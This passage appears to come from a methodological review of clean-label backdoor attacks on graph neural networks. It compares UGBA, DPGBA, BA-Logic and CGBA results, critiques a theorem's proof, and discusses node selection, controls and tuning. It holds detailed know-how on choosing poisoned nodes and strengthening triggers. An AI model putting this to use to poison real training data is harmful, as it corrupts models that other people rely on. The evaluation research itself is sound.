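The attackers in DPGBA and UGBA both give labels to nodes that had none. UGBA's attacker chooses them from the unlabelled nodes that a GNN assigns to a class other than the target. Anyone who starts from the released code should confirm that it draws from the same sets. In both papers' experiments on Cora, the attacker adds ten poisoned nodes to a labelled set of 217 or 271 nodes, depending on whether the 10% that get labels are 10% of the training graph or of the whole dataset. This enlarges the labelled set by about 4%, and every original training node keeps its label and gets no trigger.

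A clean-label attacker limited to labelled nodes has to poison existing training examples, so each poisoned node leaves the target class with one fewer clean example. This might lower the victim's accuracy on clean inputs even though every label is true. In the BA-Logic experiments on Cora, with a graph convolutional network (GCN) as the victim, clean accuracy falls from 83.8% to 80.0% under UGBA-C and to 74.2% under EBA-C. Under BA-Logic, with the same budget of 100 nodes, it falls only to 83.6%, so the loss of clean examples can't fully explain the larger drops.

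#### Parts of DPGBA that assumed false labels

Adapting DPGBA also requires deciding which nodes one of its loss terms should use as references. This term pulls the surrogate's internal representations of triggered nodes towards those of labelled target-class nodes. In the original setting, these reference nodes carry no triggers. In the clean-label version, some of them are the poisoned nodes, and unless the experimenter excludes them, the term partly pulls the representations of triggered nodes towards those of other triggered nodes.

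DPGBA also gives more weight to nodes that are hard to attack. A triggered node gets the weight $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the surrogate's predicted probability that the node is in the target class. For a target-class node, $p$ is high with or without a trigger, so weights computed on the poisoned nodes would no longer measure how well the trigger works. Zhang, Dai and colleagues describe the weights in terms of poisoned nodes, but their formula sums over the unlabelled ones. The weights in the formula therefore remain a useful measure, which may be lost if an implementation follows the description instead.

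### The adapted attacks on BA-Logic's benchmark

Zhang, Ma and Dai report the following success rates with a GCN as the victim. They poison 100 nodes on Cora and Pubmed and 200 on Flickr and Arxiv, and average over five runs.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 18.2% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EBA-C | 29.1% | 31.9% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| GTA-C | 32.5% | 38.8% | 48.1% | 37.2% |
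| ECGBA | 34.8% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| DPGBA-C | 59.6% | 64.2% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| UGBA-C | 68.3% | 71.2% | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| BA-Logic | 98.5% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

With the other two victim architectures, every figure stays within seven points of these. BA-Logic's lead is far too large to be noise.

Zhang, Ma and Dai's explanation is that the triggers of the older attacks stay unimportant to the model. They use GNNExplainer to find the nodes that mattered most to the prediction for each poisoned node, then count how many belong to the trigger. Among the three most important nodes on Cora, trigger nodes make up 12.3% for ERBA, 21.0% for GTA-C, 33.8% for DPGBA-C and 42.4% for UGBA-C. The four attacks rank in the same order by success rate.

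This fits the logistic example, but it is weaker evidence for a cause than it looks. A model that has learned a trigger will both rely on it and predict the attacker's class when it appears at test time, so importance and success partly measure the same thing. Low importance on poisoned nodes is also expected whenever the label is true, because the node's own content is enough to predict it. Zhang, Ma and Dai don't measure importance for the dirty-label versions, so their results don't show how high it is when these attacks work.

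BA-Logic's ablation is better evidence. The loss term that gives the method its name requires the target-class score to be more sensitive to the trigger's features than to the clean neighbours' features, by a set margin. In a linear model, that sensitivity is the learned weight, the $w$ of the example. Removing only this term greatly lowers the success rate on both Pubmed and Arxiv, so optimising for important triggers does appear to help.

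When Zhang, Ma and Dai go from 100 to 300 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, UGBA-C rises only from 71.1% to 71.5%, GTA-C rises from 38.4% to 38.7%, and DPGBA-C stays at 64.2%. This is hard to explain if the only problem is that each poisoned node pulls too weakly. Weak pulls should add up, and in the logistic model, tripling the number of poisoned nodes can add as much as $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ to the trigger's weight. Something else seems to limit these attacks, perhaps the triggers themselves or a surrogate that no longer resembles the victim.

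### What the theorem proves

Zhang, Ma and Dai also offer a theorem. For a node $v_i$ of class $y_i$ with a trigger attached, they bound the probability that the model predicts the target class:

$$P(f(v_i) = y_t) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i (1-\gamma)^2 \, \|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}\|_2^2}{2 d S^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\deg_i$ the number of neighbours, $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_i}$ the average feature vectors of the two classes, $S$ the largest absolute value of any feature, and $\gamma$ the importance rate of the trigger. The bound rises with $\gamma$, so they conclude that unimportant triggers lead to poor attacks.

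No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if it falls below 1. Cora has 1,433 features, and with 5,429 links among 2,708 nodes the average node has about four neighbours. The features record whether a word occurs, so $S = 1$, and the squared distance between two class averages can't exceed 1,433. It would reach that value only if every word in the dictionary occurred in all papers of one class and in none of the other. Even for these impossible classes, and with $\gamma = 0$, the bound is

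$$2{,}866 \cdot e^{-2} \approx 388$$

Real classes are much closer together, so the bound is about 2,866. In the impossible case, a node would need at least 16 neighbours to bring the bound below 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything for a typical node on Cora.

The proof doesn't reach the stated result either. The penultimate inequality contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$, but the chain that ends the proof omits it, so trigger importance doesn't appear in the final line. The factor can't be dropped as a simplification, because it is never greater than 1 and removing it makes the bound smaller, which is a stronger claim than the preceding step supports. In the same chain, Zhang, Ma and Dai replace the distance between the class averages after multiplication by the weight matrix $W$ with the norm of $W$ times the original distance. That product is never smaller than the distance it replaces,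 but the proof requires a replacement that is never larger.

A repaired proof would still not explain why clean-label attacks fail. In the proof, $\gamma$ becomes the share of a node's neighbours that are trigger nodes. This share depends on how many trigger nodes the attacker connects, not on what the model has learned, so GTA-C and BA-Logic could have the same $\gamma$. The proof also assumes that trigger features average out to those of the target class, which isn't true of random triggers. Most importantly, the proof doesn't use the labels of the poisoned nodes, so the same bound would apply to dirty-label attacks, which succeed more than 90% of the time.

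### One attack with both kinds of label

None of this measures how much of the drop comes from the labels, which requires running the same attack with and without relabelling in the same code. Xing and colleagues did this with their own attack, CGBA (not the label-only attack CBAG from the previous section). CGBA adds no nodes or links. The attacker finds the target-class node with the most neighbours and copies its largest feature values into the same positions in each poisoned node. In the main experiments, the trigger covers 5% of the features and the poisoning rate is 4%.

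Xing and colleagues test every class as the target, on three GNN architectures. Averaged over the target classes, the success rates without and with relabelling are:

| Target model | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% / 95.8% | 98.1% / 99.5% | 76.0% / 82.2% | 98.8% / 99.5% |
| ChebNet | 87.8% / 96.8% | 98.9% / 99.5% | 89.1% / 93.0% | 98.5% / 99.4% |
| ARMAConv | 89.3% / 97.2% | 99.2% / 99.5% | 89.3% / 92.9% | 84.9% / 79.2% |

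Relabelling helps the attack in eleven of the twelve cells, by 8 to 15 points on Cora and by very little on CiteSeer. The exception is ARMAConv on Flickr, mostly because of one target class, where the attack succeeds 98.5% of the time without relabelling and 52.1% with it. Xing and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary across runs, so this isolated reversal is hard to interpret.

The effect varies widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. With GraphSAGE on Cora, keeping true labels lowers CGBA's success rate from 96.8% to 95.0% when the target is class 0, but from 98.5% to 47.6% when it is class 2. The papers on UGBA and BA-Logic use only class 0. If all three papers number Cora's classes the same way, an experimenter who also uses only class 0 is testing a class on which CGBA barely needs false labels.

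#### The two arms poison different nodes

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because Xing and colleagues also choose the poisoned nodes differently in each arm. They poison nodes of the target class in the clean-label arm and randomly chosen nodes in the dirty-label arm. The two sets of nodes may therefore differ in how typical they are and how many neighbours they have, as well as in whether their labels are true.

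If the random draw covers all classes, the dirty-label arm also includes nodes that already belong to the target class and keep a true label. Each class has 20 labelled training nodes on Cora and Pubmed, so this would apply to one in seven picks on Cora and one in three on Pubmed. This probably makes the benefit of false labels look smaller than it is, especially on Pubmed.

An experimenter can't poison the same nodes for the same target class in both the clean-label and dirty-label arms, because a node with a false label can't belong to the target class. But the differences can cancel out over a set of runs. For each class $a$, the experimenter picks a group of nodes from that class and poisons it once with its true label and $a$ as the target, then once for each other class $b$, with the nodes relabeled $b$ and $b$ as the target. On Cora, which has seven classes, this takes seven clean-label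 runs and 42 dirty-label ones. Every group of nodes then appears in both arms, and within each arm every class is the target equally often, so the difference between the arms' averages reflects the labels.

#### Why CGBA loses so little

CGBA's trigger is probably one reason for the small gap. It consists of features that a target-class node has, so some of them count as evidence for the class before any poisoning. In the logistic example, $w$ would start above zero. The number of poisoned nodes also supports this explanation. If the 4% refers to labelled training nodes, the attacker poisons five or six nodes on Cora and two on Pubmed, which are very few to teach a model a new pattern.

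Xing and colleagues also test the same feature values in random positions. With GraphSAGE and class 0 of Cora, the success rate falls from 95.0% to 64.2%, and on Flickr from 100% to zero. This fits the same explanation, but if the positions differ from node to node, the control also lacks a consistent pattern for the model to learn.

CGBA's modest loss therefore doesn't carry over to attacks that attach new nodes. For those, Xing and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they also adapted UGBA to clean labels. Their version succeeds on 87.1% to 92.3% of Cora's test nodes when class 0 is the target, and almost always on Flickr. Zhang, Ma and Dai report 68–69% on Cora and 66–69% on Flickr for attacks of the same name. On Flickr, Xing and colleagues may just have poisoned more nodes, since 4% of their training set is 1,785 nodes and Zhang, Ma and Dai poison 200. On Cora, Xing and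 colleagues would have poisoned fewer if they used only labelled nodes, because they had at most 20 to choose from. With 20 nodes, Zhang, Ma and Dai's UGBA-C reaches 51.3%.

The victim architectures and data splits differ, and a single poisoned node has more influence among 140 labelled nodes than in a larger set. Still, the gap between the results is so large that it is hard to treat 68% as a measure of UGBA's performance without false labels.

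### The missing positive control

A positive control is a run of a re-implemented attack in its original setting, to check that the code reproduces the published result. Zhang, Ma and Dai report no such run for GTA, UGBA or DPGBA, and no other run in which these attacks may relabel. The published results for Cora would have given them a target to hit:

| Attack | With relabelling, 10 nodes (published) | Without relabelling, 10 nodes | Without relabelling, 100 nodes |
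|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 90.3–91.6% | not reported | 32.5% |
| UGBA | 95.1–97.0% | 15.3% | 68.3% |
| DPGBA | 96.7% | 17.9% | 59.6% |

The figures with relabelling come from two papers, one by Dai, Lin and colleagues and the other by Zhang, Dai and colleagues. Both average over three architectures. Where they report the same attack, their figures agree to within two points, but the teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. A working re-implementation should produce similar values under the same conditions.

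With ten poisoned nodes, the clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA have success rates about 80 percentage points lower than the published attacks. As with GTA on Pubmed, the label restriction may not be the only cause. If the control had reached 95% in Zhang, Ma and Dai's code, a broken implementation would be an implausible explanation, but at 60% the low clean-label scores would be weak evidence about the effect of the restriction.

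A few more runs would show at which step the success rate falls. After reproducing the published result, the experimenter can move to the new split and budget with relabelling still allowed, which measures the effect of the protocol. The next run poisons unlabelled target-class nodes and gives them their true labels, so the victim gets extra labels, none of them false, and keeps all its clean examples. The last run poisons labelled target-class nodes, as in UGBA-C. The drop between the last two runs measures the effect of using up clean examples, and the drop before that measures the combined effect of giving up false labels and the nodes that carried them. These runs need little computing time, since Zhang, Ma and Dai report that UGBA and DPGBA each train in under 70 seconds on Flickr and on Arxiv.

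A successful control doesn't validate the adaptation, because the code that runs only when relabelling is off can still contain an error, such as training the surrogate on the wrong labels. The experimenter can look for this error by measuring the success rate on both the surrogate and a victim with the same architecture. If the triggers work on nearly every node for the surrogate but on only a third of them for the victim, the two models were probably trained on different labels.

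## Choosing which nodes to poison when only the target class is available

A clean-label attacker's candidate pool is the set of labelled nodes in the target class, and the attack's selection rule is the procedure for choosing among them. Earlier attackers mostly chose from a much larger pool, made up mostly of nodes from other classes. Some of their rules can be applied within the target class, but UGBA's rule doesn't define a choice there. A small pool can also force different rules to pick the same nodes.

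### The published rules

According to Dai, Lin and colleagues, SBA and GTA choose their poisoned nodes at random. DPGBA also chooses at random, from the unlabelled nodes. Its trigger generator follows UGBA's design, but it doesn't use UGBA's selection rule. Dai, Lin and colleagues object that random selection can waste much of the budget on similar nodes from the same part of the graph.

UGBA therefore looks for nodes that are typical but different from each other. The attacker trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to compute a representation and a predicted class for each unlabelled node. For every predicted class except the target class, the attacker sorts the nodes into $K$ clusters with K-means, a standard method of grouping similar vectors, and gives each node the score

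$$m(v_i) = \|h_i - h_c\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the node's representation, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of neighbours and $\lambda$ is a weight. A node close to the centre is typical of its cluster. The degree term penalises nodes with many neighbours, because a false label on such a node would also harm the predictions for its neighbours and make the attack easier to notice.

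By this reasoning, the attacker should take the nodes with the lowest scores, but the UGBA paper says that UGBA takes those with the highest. Someone who followed that sentence would poison atypical nodes with many neighbours. The sentence is probably a slip, because *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author, describes the nodes UGBA selects as lying at the cluster centres.

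The number of nodes per cluster is

$$n = \frac{\Delta_P}{(C-1)K}$$

where $\Delta_P$ is the number of nodes the attacker may poison and $C$ is the number of classes. UGBA thus splits its budget among the non-target classes. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora and one cluster per class, $n$ is $10/6 \approx 1.7$, so the original rule already needs some rounding.

The clean-label attacks look for difficult nodes instead. ECGBA, as Zhang, Ma and Dai describe it, picks nodes that a surrogate GCN misclassifies. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, propose an attack that writes its trigger into node features. They call it CGBA, like the unrelated attack by Xing and colleagues. Their attacker trains a GCN on clean data and computes

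$$\text{Score}(v_i) = -\left(p(y_t \mid v_i) + \beta \cdot \deg(v_i)\right)$$

for each node of the target class, where $p(y_t \mid v_i)$ is the probability that the GCN gives to the target class. The highest scores go to nodes that the GCN thinks unlikely to belong to their own class and that have few neighbours.

BA-Logic drops the degree and adds a measure of general uncertainty. Its score is

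$$U(v_i) = \left(1 - p(y_t \mid v_i)\right) - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p(y_j \mid v_i) \log p(y_j \mid v_i)$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class and largest when it assigns every class the same probability. The attacker poisons the labelled target-class nodes with the highest scores.

### Which difficult node is better?

A node can be difficult because the model is unsure or because it is confidently wrong, and the rules treat these cases differently. Suppose there are three classes, as on Pubmed, and the model makes the following predictions for three nodes of the target class. The last column uses natural logarithms.

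| Node | Probability of target class | Probabilities of other classes | Misclassified? | BA-Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05 | No | 0.10 + 0.39 = 0.49 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | No | 0.60 + 1.09 = 1.69 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05 | Yes | 0.95 + 0.39 = 1.34 |

BA-Logic would poison B first. Xia and colleagues' rule would choose C if all three nodes had the same degree. A rule that accepts only misclassified nodes would also choose C.

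Zhang, Ma and Dai prefer uncertain nodes because those nodes' features form no regular pattern that could compete with the trigger. But under the logistic model from the previous section, node C is the better choice, with a residual error of 0.95 against 0.60 for node B. Node C also looks like a member of another class, as do the test nodes that the attacker wants to redirect.

None of these researchers reports testing the entropy term on its own. Its influence depends on the dataset. The first part of the score never exceeds 1, while the maximum entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ with Pubmed's three classes and $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$ with Arxiv's forty. On Arxiv, the same formula can therefore rank nodes mainly by entropy.

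Low confidence in a node's label is also a common sign of an annotation error. If some labels are wrong, these rules may select nodes from other classes that were mislabelled as the target class, so the attacker would benefit from false labels without changing any. In Zhang, Ma and Dai's experiments, however, random label errors lowered BA-Logic's success rate, perhaps because they also damaged the GCN that selects the nodes.

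### What the older rules become inside the target class

Random selection is easy to adapt, since the attacker only has to draw from the target class instead. But it becomes weaker, because many target-class nodes resemble A and a random draw will include plenty of them.

UGBA's selection rule can't run in the clean-label setting because it picks unlabelled nodes outside the target class, and the clean-label pool contains only labelled nodes from the target class. Zhang, Ma and Dai write that their main comparison faithfully preserved each method's way of selecting nodes, but this is impossible for UGBA. In their adaptation note, they say only that the poisoned nodes come from the target class.

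The most obvious repair, clustering the labelled target-class nodes and taking those nearest the centres, would favour A, the least useful node in the example. Typical nodes suited the original attack because they resembled the nodes to which the attacker would later add the trigger. In the target class, however, typical nodes are the ones the model fits most easily without the trigger.

An experimenter could also keep the instruction to use only nodes whose predicted class isn't the target class. Among labelled target-class nodes, this selects the ones that the GCN misclassifies, such as C. Either repair could reasonably be called UGBA-C, but the two would poison almost opposite kinds of nodes.

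The budget formula also needs to change. If the code clusters only the target class but still divides by $(C-1)K$, it will poison a sixth of the intended number of nodes on Cora, or about 17 instead of 100. The degree term loses its original purpose, since a true label doesn't mislead a node's neighbours. It may still help because a GNN that averages over neighbours gives less weight to a trigger attached by a single link if the node has many other links.

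ECGBA was designed as a clean-label attack, so its selection rule should need no change, but Zhang, Ma and Dai's description of the rule is unclear. They say it selects nodes "misclassified as target classes" by the surrogate. Read literally, this means nodes from other classes, and the candidate pool contains none. They probably mean target-class nodes that the surrogate assigns to other classes. However, they also say that their own rule improves ECGBA's "uncertainty metric", which suggests that ECGBA uses a continuous score rather than a test for errors.

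A rule that selects only misclassified nodes can run out of them, because a GCN usually fits most of the labelled nodes it trained on. If the pool contains 140 nodes and the surrogate misclassifies 5% of them, only seven qualify, whatever the budget. Ranking all nodes by confidence avoids the shortage. The experimenter can also train the surrogate on four fifths of the labelled nodes, score the remaining fifth, and rotate until every node has a score from a model trained without its label. This should help BA-Logic's rule as well, because BA-Logic measures uncertainty on the same nodes it uses to train its GCN.

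### When the pool is too small for rules to differ

Suppose the pool contains $N_t$ labelled target-class nodes and the attacker poisons $b$ of them. If $b > N_t/2$, the selections made by any two rules share at least $2b - N_t$ nodes. A random selection shares $b^2/N_t$ nodes on average with any other selection of the same size. The selections converge as $b$ approaches $N_t$, and at $b = N_t$ every rule selects the whole pool.

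Zhang, Ma and Dai poison 100 nodes of class 0 on Cora. The copy of Cora in PyTorch Geometric, the software library they use, has 351 nodes in that class. They hide half of all nodes during training, which leaves about 176 in class 0 if the split is random. They don't state what share of the remaining nodes has labels, so we don't know how many labeled class 0 nodes the attack can choose from. The following table gives this number for several possible shares.

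| Labelled share of all Cora nodes | Labelled nodes in class 0 | Minimum overlap of two rules, 100 nodes each | Average overlap with a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | Too few nodes | Too few nodes |
| 28.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 140 | 60 | 71 |
| 50% | 176 | 24 | 57 |

The 10% row follows the protocol of UGBA and DPGBA, under which the BA-Logic budget would be almost three times the size of the pool. The 50% row assumes that every node in the training graph has a label, and the 40% row assumes that a tenth of the dataset goes to validation instead. Zhang, Ma and Dai mention a validation set but don't give its size. Even with the largest pool, an attack that chooses at random would poison, on average, 57 of the 100 nodes that BA-Logic's rule would choose. Experiments on Cora with this budget can therefore show only part of the difference between selection rules.

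A pool that is too small may go unnoticed. If the pool has only 35 nodes, code that sorts it and keeps the first 100 will return all 35 without an error, and a results table will still list the budget as 100. On Arxiv, Zhang, Ma and Dai test budgets of up to 480 nodes. With half the graph hidden, a budget of 480 requires at least 960 nodes in class 0, even if every training node has a label. Arxiv's forty classes vary in size, so the experimenter should check the size of class 0 before running such a test.

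The target class and the data split matter as much as the budget. Xia and colleagues train on 70% of the nodes and target class 3 on Cora. If they use the same numbering, class 3 is the largest class, with 818 nodes, so their pool has about 570. Selection rules can differ far more in which nodes they choose from a pool that size than from one of at most 176 nodes.

An experimenter can measure how much two selection rules differ by comparing the nodes they select. Zhang, Ma and Dai use a suitable measure, the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They compare BA-Logic's selections before and after damaging the labels, and find more overlap when they remove labels from all classes than when they falsify labels or remove them only from the target class. When they remove labels only from the target class, some of the change occurs because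 nodes that lose their labels also leave the candidate pool.

The overlap between BA-Logic's selection and those of the other attacks is not reported. Such a figure would have to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of 100 nodes from a pool of 140 have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.55. With ten nodes from the same pool, the overlap is about 0.04, so selection rules are much easier to tell apart when the budget is small.

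### Giving every attack the same selection rule

The exchange experiment by Zhang, Ma and Dai covers six earlier attacks on four datasets. The table shows success rates with BA-Logic's selection rule beside those from the main comparison, all as percentages averaged over three target architectures.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 18.9 → 21.8 | 20.0 → 23.0 | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
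| EBA-C | 29.3 → 33.3 | 31.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 34.2 | 28.0 → 31.1 |
| ECGBA | 34.8 → 56.8 | 40.7 → 58.4 | 40.7 → 62.1 | 26.1 → 54.9 |
| GTA-C | 34.6 → 32.5 | 41.1 → 41.6 | 48.0 → 51.7 | 36.0 → 38.0 |
| UGBA-C | 68.3 → 68.9 | 68.7 → 68.9 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 70.8 → 70.8 |
| DPGBA-C | 59.5 → 67.9 | 65.8 → 70.3 | 69.4 → 71.4 | 59.5 → 69.1 |

The baselines improve in 20 of the 24 comparisons, although Zhang, Ma and Dai say that all of them improve. GTA-C gets worse on Cora, ERBA stays near zero on Arxiv, and UGBA-C's success rates on Flickr and Arxiv are unchanged to two decimal places. In 22 of the 24 cases, all except ECGBA and EBA-C on Cora, the clean accuracy with the new rule equals the average from the main comparison to two decimal places. Zhang, Ma and Dai do not comment on this.

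BA-Logic still leads after the exchange, succeeding on 97% to 100% of test nodes. The best earlier attack on each dataset is 27 to 29 percentage points behind, so better selection alone doesn't make the older triggers competitive.

The ranking of the older attacks changes much more. In the main comparison, ECGBA does worse than GTA-C on Flickr and Arxiv and about as well on Cora and Pubmed. When both use the same selection rule, ECGBA is ahead on all four datasets, by 10 to 24 points. DPGBA-C overtakes UGBA-C on Pubmed and nearly catches up with it on Cora and Arxiv. The older trigger that works best without false labels differs between the two tables.

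#### Why ECGBA gains so much

Zhang, Ma and Dai attribute ECGBA's improvement to the entropy term, since their rule also requires a node's prediction to be uncertain across the other classes. That may be right, but ECGBA's old rule should already have selected difficult nodes. On Cora, two rules with similar aims and a budget of 100 would select many of the same nodes, so a 22-point jump is surprising.

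ECGBA may have accepted only misclassified nodes and been unable to fill its budget. The exchange would then have increased the number of poisoned nodes as well as changing which ones were poisoned, and some of the gain would come from poisoning more nodes. Reporting how many nodes each attack poisoned would settle this.

#### Why UGBA-C gains nothing

UGBA-C barely changes, although a clustering rule should pick very different nodes from an uncertainty rule. Its triggers may work equally well on any target-class node, or its adapted rule may already have selected nearly the same nodes as BA-Logic's. The small pool could cause some of this overlap on Cora, but probably not on Flickr, where an average class has about 12,750 nodes and the attacker poisons only 200. Comparing the lists of poisoned nodes would show whether UGBA's triggers really work equally well whichever nodes are chosen.

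#### Random selection

Zhang, Ma and Dai also say that attacks with random selection, such as ERBA and DPGBA, improve only a little, and conclude that the trigger matters most. But DPGBA-C gains 8.3 points on Cora and 9.6 on Arxiv, more than any attack except ECGBA. GTA also selects nodes at random in its original form, yet GTA-C gains only one point on average over the four datasets. The benefit of a better selection rule therefore depends on the trigger. A better rule can't help ERBA if the model hardly learns its random triggers from any node, while DPGBA's triggers may be strong enough to work once the selected nodes are difficult enough.

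### Selecting whole graphs

Researchers who attack graph classification face the same choice among training graphs of the target class. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) select graphs that a model classifies with low confidence or often forgets, meaning that it classifies them correctly and then gets them wrong later in training. They report substantially higher success rates than existing methods on several datasets, including the molecule collection NCI1, with little loss of clean accuracy.

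Counting forgetting events could also help the attacker choose nodes. Once a GCN has fitted its training nodes, its final predictions may be confident for nearly all of them, but the counts show which nodes were difficult to fit. The attacker has to store the surrogate's predictions throughout training, but doesn't need to hold back any labels.

*Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks* (Meguro, Kato and colleagues, 2024) pairs graphs from the target class with graphs from other classes according to their positions in the model's representation space. According to Zhang, Ma and Dai, this selects graphs far from the decision boundary, which is roughly the opposite of choosing by low confidence. Meguro and colleagues still report success rates up to 50% higher than those of an earlier clean-label attack with fixed triggers.

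The two results don't contradict each other, because both teams also changed the trigger. Meguro and colleagues use gradients to place theirs, while Wang and colleagues put the trigger nodes far apart in the graph so that their influence spreads further. Comparing the complete attacks therefore can't show whether borderline or typical graphs are better to poison.

### Separating the gain from selection and the gain from the trigger

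To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs four versions of the attack, combining each selection rule with each kind of trigger:

| | Old trigger | New trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Old selection rule | $a_{00}$ | $a_{01}$ |
| New selection rule | $a_{10}$ | $a_{11}$ |

Each entry is a success rate. The new selection rule raises it by $a_{10} - a_{00}$ with the old trigger and by $a_{11} - a_{01}$ with the new one. If these two gains differ, the rule and the trigger interact, so the effect of selection can't be given as a single number.

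The exchange experiment fills only three of the four cells. For DPGBA on Arxiv, $a_{00}$ is 59.5%, $a_{10}$ is 69.1% and $a_{11}$, which is BA-Logic itself, is 98.0%. The missing cell, $a_{01}$, is the success rate of BA-Logic's triggers on randomly chosen nodes, and the other three cells don't determine it. If it were 95%, BA-Logic's rule would add only 3 points to the success rate of its own triggers, and most of the 38.5-point gap between the attacks would come from the triggers. If it were 75%, the rule would add 23 points, and choosing good nodes would be essential to BA-Logic.

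Zhang, Ma and Dai compare the full BA-Logic attack with versions that lack the selection rule, the loss term for important triggers, or both, on Pubmed and Arxiv and with two target architectures. The full attack has a higher success rate than the version with random nodes, and its results vary much less between runs. But Zhang, Ma and Dai describe a large drop only for the versions without the loss term. This supports their view that BA-Logic succeeds mainly because of its triggers, at least with the budgets they used.

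In describing their ablation, Zhang, Ma and Dai say that the version without the selection rule takes random nodes "from the training graph", but they don't mention the target class. If they meant this literally, most of the poisoned nodes on Arxiv would probably come from other classes and keep those classes' labels. The model would then learn to associate the trigger with the wrong classes, and the comparison would exaggerate the value of the selection rule. A proper control draws random nodes from the same pool that the rule uses.

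Dai, Lin and colleagues ran a similar ablation for UGBA, removing the selection rule, the similarity constraint, or both, and retuning the hyperparameters for each reduced version. Random selection again lowered the success rate and made the results more variable. But their experiment allowed relabelling, so it shows that typical nodes from other classes are a good choice for a dirty-label attacker. It gives no reason to expect the same of typical nodes from the target class.

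Success rates close to 100% make the four cells harder to interpret. A rise from 95% to 98% is smaller in percentage points than DPGBA-C's rise from 59.5% to 69.1%, but it removes more than half of the remaining failures, while DPGBA-C's removes about a quarter. The experimenter can leave more room for improvement by poisoning fewer nodes. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, BA-Logic's success rate is 65%, and the nodes chosen by the different selection rules overlap far less than with 100.

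The experimenter has to retrain the trigger generator on the selected nodes in each cell, because triggers made for one selection may work poorly with another. The cells with random selection also need a new draw in every run. Otherwise, the average is based on a single set of nodes, which may be unusually good or bad, and the comparison can't show whether a selection rule reliably beats random selection.

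## Hyperparameters and attack budget: keep the published values or tune again

A published attack comes with values for its hyperparameters, the settings that someone has to fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the weights of the terms in the loss. For dirty-label attacks, researchers chose these values in experiments with false labels. Anyone who adapts an attack can keep the published values or search for new ones. They also have to set the attack budget, which can strongly affect how far the attack leads or trails the others.

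### Why published values can stop fitting

UGBA's generator minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for success on the surrogate and one for similarity between the trigger and its node. Suppose that, in the logistic model from earlier, the trigger has a feature of size $x$, which adds $wx$ to the score for the target class. The success term then pulls $x$ upwards with a strength of

$$(1-\sigma(m+wx)) \cdot w$$

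For $x = 1$ and a node with a margin of $-3$, the pull is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ once a flipped label has raised $w$ to 3. With a true label, $w$ reaches only 0.17 in the same training time, and the pull is 0.16. A similarity weight that balanced the two terms with flipped labels is therefore about nine times too large with true labels, so the generator may produce triggers that resemble their nodes but have little other effect.

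Reducing the weight on UGBA's similarity loss would make the attack stronger but easier to spot. With a weight of zero, UGBA would lose the unnoticeability it was designed for. Anyone who tunes the weight should therefore accept only values that keep triggers as similar to the nodes they attach to as the threat model requires.

The surrogate takes a fixed number of training steps between generator updates. A number that was enough with flipped labels may be too small with true labels, in which case the generator trains against a surrogate that hasn't learned the trigger yet. The attacker can add surrogate steps, but can't make the victim train for longer.

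Longer training may not help anyway if the victim uses weight decay, a penalty that pulls every learned weight towards zero. In the logistic model, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ stops the trigger's weight from growing when

$$1-\sigma(m+w) = \lambda w$$

Flipping a test node with a margin of $-3$ requires $w$ to exceed 3. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the value that Zhang, Ma and Dai list for their GNNs, a node with a flipped label and $m=-3$ brings $w$ to about 6.4, while a node with a true label and $m=3$ brings it only to about 1.7, however long training lasts. The victim's weight decay and training length are part of the protocol, so they should be the same for every attack, and no attacker should tune them.

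### Keeping or tuning

Keeping the published values keeps changes to the attack small, and readers can check the values against the original paper. But the attack may then score low only because those values don't suit the new setting. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fair protocol gives every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which doesn't necessarily mean using the same hyperparameters.

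*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods for making models treat groups of people more equally. It tunes each method separately on every dataset, searching over optimisers, learning rates, weight decay and the method's own hyperparameters. The benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours. The paper warns that using the same hyperparameters across baselines and datasets can bias a comparison.

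Graph backdoor attacks are much faster to tune. UGBA and DPGBA each train in about a minute on Arxiv, so trying 20 settings of each, with five runs per setting, would take about 3.3 hours, plus the time to train the victim models.

But an experimenter who tunes one attack has to tune the others about as hard. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving a baseline the same attention as the method under study, and *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) points out that tuning alone could explain the difference between a tuned and an untuned method. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), which concerns models of physical systems, unequal tuning changed the apparent gap between methods by orders of magnitude.

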